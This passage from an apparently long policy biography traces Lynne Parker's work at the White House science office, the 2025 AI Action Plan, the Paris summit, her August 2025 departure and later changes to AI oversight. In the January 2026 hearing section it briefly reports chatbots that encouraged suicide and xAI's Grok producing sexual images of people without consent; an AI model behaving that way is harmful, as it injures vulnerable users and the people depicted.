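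The large developers mostly agreed about state laws. Google asked for "federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models", meaning that federal law would override state rules on the most advanced systems. OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of regulations", and Meta also wanted federal law to override state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed instead to the state legislatures that had begun to deal with fairness in AI. Parker had also objected to a patchwork in 2021, but overriding state laws without passing a federal one would leave nothing in their place. Not all the companies asking for a "light-touch" national policy wanted the kind of governance she had praised that year.

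Individual commenters largely disagreed with the AI companies about copyright. Many individuals described training on creative work without permission as theft, and some wanted AI development to stop. OpenAI and Google wanted the law to allow such training. Some other organisations also argued that fair use, which allows certain uses of protected work without the owner's permission, should stay flexible enough for innovation.

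It is hard to tell how much any of this influenced the plan. The IAPP compared the final document with the 755 comments not submitted by individuals and found that it left out copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses, which were three of the most common concerns in those comments. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, and concluded that the plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns.

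Both results could mean that companies had more influence than individuals. A simpler explanation is that the administration already agreed with much of what companies wanted, since Trump had set the goal of dominance before anyone commented. The quality of the evidence in the comments is unlikely to explain the pattern, at least if they resemble those in the wider study by Tran and colleagues. In that study, universities, governments, trade groups and civil society organisations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length.

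### The request on research strategy

OSTP opened a second consultation, run by the same coordination office, on 29 April, five days after it published the comments from the first. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked how to rewrite the national strategy for AI research, which the Biden administration had last updated in 2023. Comments were due by 29 May, and officials said they would also reuse relevant responses to the first request.

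The new notice was much closer in subject to Parker's earlier work on the 2016 and 2019 strategies. It kept the 2016 plan's focus on research that industry is unlikely to fund. It cited neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as examples of ideas that began with government funding.

The suggested areas of research included the mathematical foundations of AI, hardware, designs "beyond deep learning", scientific discovery, robots and other physical systems, national security, and education for workers. They also included standards, security, reliability, and systems that remain robust when conditions change. The list omitted the ethical and social effects of AI, one of the seven priorities in 2016, although the notice allowed comments on other subjects. The notice also did not mention keeping advanced systems under human control, which the 2016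 and 2019 strategies had discussed briefly.

The notice did not include Parker's views, and no public statement by her on this request is known. Given her history, she was probably interested in it, but the continuity with the 2016 plan does not prove that she shaped the text, since the need to fund neglected research is a standard argument in science policy. OSTP intended the new strategy to follow the AI Action Plan. The White House still described the research strategy as forthcoming when it published that plan on 23 July.

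## Parker's stated priorities, the AI Action Plan and her departure

Parker's first known engagement of 2025 outside the White House was an international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, a few days after OSTP asked the public for ideas. In Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), an OSTP spokesperson said that Parker and Sriram Krishnan would attend in a delegation led by Vice President JD Vance. Parker was already principal deputy director by then.

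### The Paris summit

The United States sent policy officials to Paris, but three anonymous sources told Reuters that no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested advanced models, would go with them. Two of the sources said the administration had cancelled trips by the institute's representatives. Other Commerce and Homeland Security officials also lost their places, so the administration may not have singled out the institute.

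Vance argued in his speech that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", Hallam (2025) reported in Deutsche Welle's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. He said that European rules on privacy and online content cost small companies too much. He also warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said would use it to seize other countries' information infrastructure.

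The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), 61 countries and regional blocs signed. China was among them. *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, cites reports that the Americans disliked the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and the passages on AI's environmental costs and the United Nations.

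French President Macron answered Vance in his closing address, though Vance had already left. He also wanted less red tape, but argued that people would reject AI as unreliable unless regulation gave them reason to trust it. Parker had made nearly the same argument in 2021. Britain refused to sign the declaration for a different reason, complaining that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. That complaint weakens the case that the American refusal was a loss for safety, since a vague declaration would not have constrained anyone building a dangerous model.

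There is no known record of Parker speaking in Paris. The only evidence that she attended is a Reuters report, published before the event, on who was due to travel.

### Her other remarks and her list of achievements

Parker's only known talk from these months was about the administrative burden of research. The National Academies' *Meeting 2 Agenda* (2025) lists a half-hour slot on 21 May 2025 for her to give OSTP's view to a committee on the subject. She said OSTP was reviewing the existing requirements and wanted detailed recommendations it could act on. She blamed the burden on the "pile-on effect" of many well-meant directives, according to McKenzie's *National Academies Seeking Ways to Cut Red Tape in Research* (2025).

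On 3 September, the committee published 53 options for simplifying the rules, according to *NASEM Releases Report on Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (Seger, 2025). Parker had left by then. Marcia McNutt, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had told the May meeting that much of the recent growth in regulation came from security rules, which the administration might want to keep. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the administration's own actions had created new certification and reporting duties.

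Kratsios was more combative in public than Parker. In April he accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear", according to *Trump's tech and science policy chief* (Mathews, 2025). In a speech at the National Academy of Sciences two days before Parker's talk, he warned of researchers dying "the death of a thousand ten-minute tasks". Parker, a former Biden official herself, wanted to cut the same paperwork but credited the people who had created it with good intentions. Kratsios's speeches are therefore evidence of OSTP's direction but not of her opinions.

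Parker's farewell post is the best evidence of her priorities, because she chose what to mention. MeriTalk reported that she highlighted national initiatives in AI innovation and education, progress on drones, and a "gold standard" for science. ExecutiveGov also listed hypersonics, nuclear policy and partnerships. These were the office's achievements as much as hers, and the post does not show which of them she worked on.

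AI education is the item closest to her work in Tennessee. In April 2025, Trump signed an order that created a Presidential AI Challenge for students and teachers and a task force to coordinate federal work on AI education, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The National Science Foundation opened applications for the challenge that August.

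Trump signed three orders in June 2025 to speed up domestic drone production, secure American airspace and revive supersonic flight. The White House's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on Drones, Flying Cars, and Supersonics* (2025) quotes Kratsios, who blamed "decades of regulatory gridlock" for the country's slow progress. In August 2026, after Parker had left, officials continued the work by meeting representatives of roughly 40 drone companies at the first White House "Drone Dominance" event, according to Breaking Defense's *Drone companies, Trump admin leaders meet for first White House ‘Drone Dominance’* (2026).

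The science policy began with an executive order of 23 May 2025, which gave OSTP's director 30 days to tell agencies how to apply "gold standard science". Kratsios issued the guidance on 23 June. Seger (2025) explained in *OSTP Issues Guidance for Executive Order on Restoring Gold Standard Science* that the guidance set nine principles for research that agencies conduct or use, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. Agencies had until 22 August to send OSTP their plans, and they must report every year.

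Critics objected mainly to who would enforce those principles, which few scientists would dispute. In a letter to Trump released by Rep. Tonko's office (2025), Democratic members of Congress warned that the order let political appointees investigate alleged violations, discipline scientists and "correct" their findings. PEER's *Trump’s Scientific “Gold Standard” Sets Absurdly Low Bar* (2025), from a group that represents public employees, made a similar complaint about OSTP's guidance. OSTP (2025) presented the policy in that guidance as a way to keep government science "free from bias or undue influence". That describes the policy's aim, whereas the critics worried that the appointees with the power to correct science would themselves be the undue influence.

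### What is in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, one day after Trump's deadline. Its three pillars are faster innovation, American infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The copy in AGORA's database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies, often with a named agency in charge. The plan created no new legal duties for companies. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on data centre permits, AI exports, and what the White House called "woke AI" in government.

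The first pillar opens with deregulation. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and the budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal such rules. Officials would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, had begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

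The White House plan called for agencies with AI-related money to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would check whether state AI rules interfered with its own work. The plan did not include the federal override of state laws that Google and Meta had requested, and the White House promised not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much. The plan did not define "prudent", so a state could not know in advance which laws might reduce its funding.

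The plan's testing provisions give a large role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, and Chinese ones for censorship. Other agencies would get guidance on running their own evaluations, and regulators would "explore" using evaluations when applying existing law.

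This was a partial win for Anthropic, which had asked the government to keep the institute. The White House left out the compulsory tests Anthropic had also proposed, which was closer to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. Kratsios hinted at the reasoning a week later, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), when he said Biden's order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". In fact, the order had only required the largest developers to report their test results.

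The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a particular output. It calls for a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their outputs), resistance to attack, and control. The House committee's briefing defines control as ensuring that AI systems "remain in human control". The plan also made these subjects a priority for the next national research strategy, although OSTP's April request for comments on that strategy had not mentioned human control.

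The plan's reason for the research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. Parker had taken a similar view of opaque AI. The plan does not discuss what would happen if the research failed and more capable systems arrived anyway.

The White House came closest to a firm safety rule in the plan's biosecurity section. Someone could use AI to design a dangerous pathogen and then buy the parts from companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". OSTP would bring companies and agencies together to share data on suspicious customers. The rule would not cover buyers without federal funding.

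The plan covers most of the topics in OSTP's February request. Chips, data centres and energy fill the second pillar, and export controls take up much of the third. The plan addresses "explainability and assurance" through the interpretability programme and a planned assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. Its response to "regulation and governance" is mainly a list of things to cut. It treats risk chiefly as a matter of national security, with some attention to deepfakes in court and to workers who lose their jobs. It does not address copyright or recommend any measures against discrimination in lending, hiring or policing.

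### Who wrote it

OSTP led the work on the plan, according to the House committee's briefing. Thomas and colleagues describe Kratsios and David Sacks as the plan's co-authors, which matches the responsibility Trump gave them in January. Kratsios told CSIS that the team chose to write a list of actions instead of another strategy. He also said it had "ingested" the public's 10,000 comments, but he did not explain how.

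Dean Ball, OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology, probably did much of the writing. MeriTalk credits him with a "large role". *AI Action Plan*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, calls him the "primary staff drafter", which is plausible, but the source is weaker. He joined in mid-April 2025, a month after the public comment period closed and with nearly half of the 180 days gone, so somebody else must have handled the early work.

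No known source says that Parker drafted, edited or approved any part of the AI Action Plan, though she is an obvious candidate to have worked on it. She was the office's second-ranking official for the whole period and had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan. The "AI innovation" in her farewell post may refer to the Action Plan, but neither trade report of the post says so.

Parts of the plan resemble what Parker had asked Congress for in 2023. The White House wanted to make the council of agencies' chief AI officers the main body for coordinating the government's use of AI, and to sustain the national AI research resource over the long term. Both ideas had other supporters, and the National Science Foundation had been running a pilot of the research resource since 2024. At least one recommendation is hard to square with her testimony. She had wanted every agency to use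 NIST's risk framework, and the plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Her opinion of that change is unknown.

### The departures of August 2025

Less than three weeks after the plan came out, Parker announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving. MeriTalk dates the post to Monday evening, 11 August, while ExecutiveGov and FedScoop give Tuesday, 12 August. She wrote that, "with strong momentum in place", she was returning to retirement in Tennessee.

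Her explanation is believable because she had announced her retirement from the University of Tennessee before Trump chose her, and she left once the office had a confirmed director and a finished plan. Ball announced his exit the same week, to return to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as a senior fellow. Nothing in the reports points to a dispute behind either departure.

OSTP lost two people with AI expertise just as it had to start carrying out the plan. In September, FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) described the office as short of scientists, with leaders who knew more about technology. FABBS represents scientific societies and would like more scientists there, but Parker's departure can only have worsened the shortage.

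### The plan by December 2026

Agencies acted quickly on some of the research proposals. By January 2026 the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated AI laboratories and announced a centre to run the research resource. It had also promised $75 million for open AI models for science, alongside $77 million from Nvidia. OSTP issued its request for comments on burdensome federal rules in September 2025. The House committee's briefing lists the April 2025 request for comments on a research strategy, but no finished strategy.

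Kratsios was the sole witness when a House subcommittee reviewed the plan on 14 January 2026. He said the administration had "moved from strategy to execution", according to the transcript in *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said in her opening statement that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". She cited chatbots that had encouraged suicide and the thousands of sexual images that xAI's Grok had made of people without their consent. Haley Stevens, another Democrat, pointed out that the president's budget would cut $325 million from NIST. This was awkward for Kratsios because the plan depends on CAISI, which is part of NIST, for most of the testing.

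The sharpest dispute was over an order on state AI laws that Trump had signed in December 2025. The order goes well beyond the plan (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked Kratsios and Sacks to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

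Kratsios defended the order by saying that a patchwork of laws favours large companies, which can afford to comply with all of them. Lofgren called it unconstitutional and objected to blocking state laws while Congress passed none itself. Kratsios is right that varied rules burden small firms more, but that is a reason to pass a national standard before striking down state laws.

Control of AI policy has since moved away from OSTP. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the agencies for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, took over the White House's AI work in October 2026. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quoted Clayton as saying that Trump wanted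 the country to remain ahead in superintelligence and to put the American people's interests first. Clayton's task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

The former AI Safety Institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It formally remains an independent division of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November that relies on unnamed sources, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it could also expose the testers to pressure from an administration with a stake in those results. The AI Action Plan did not provide for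 the testers' independence.
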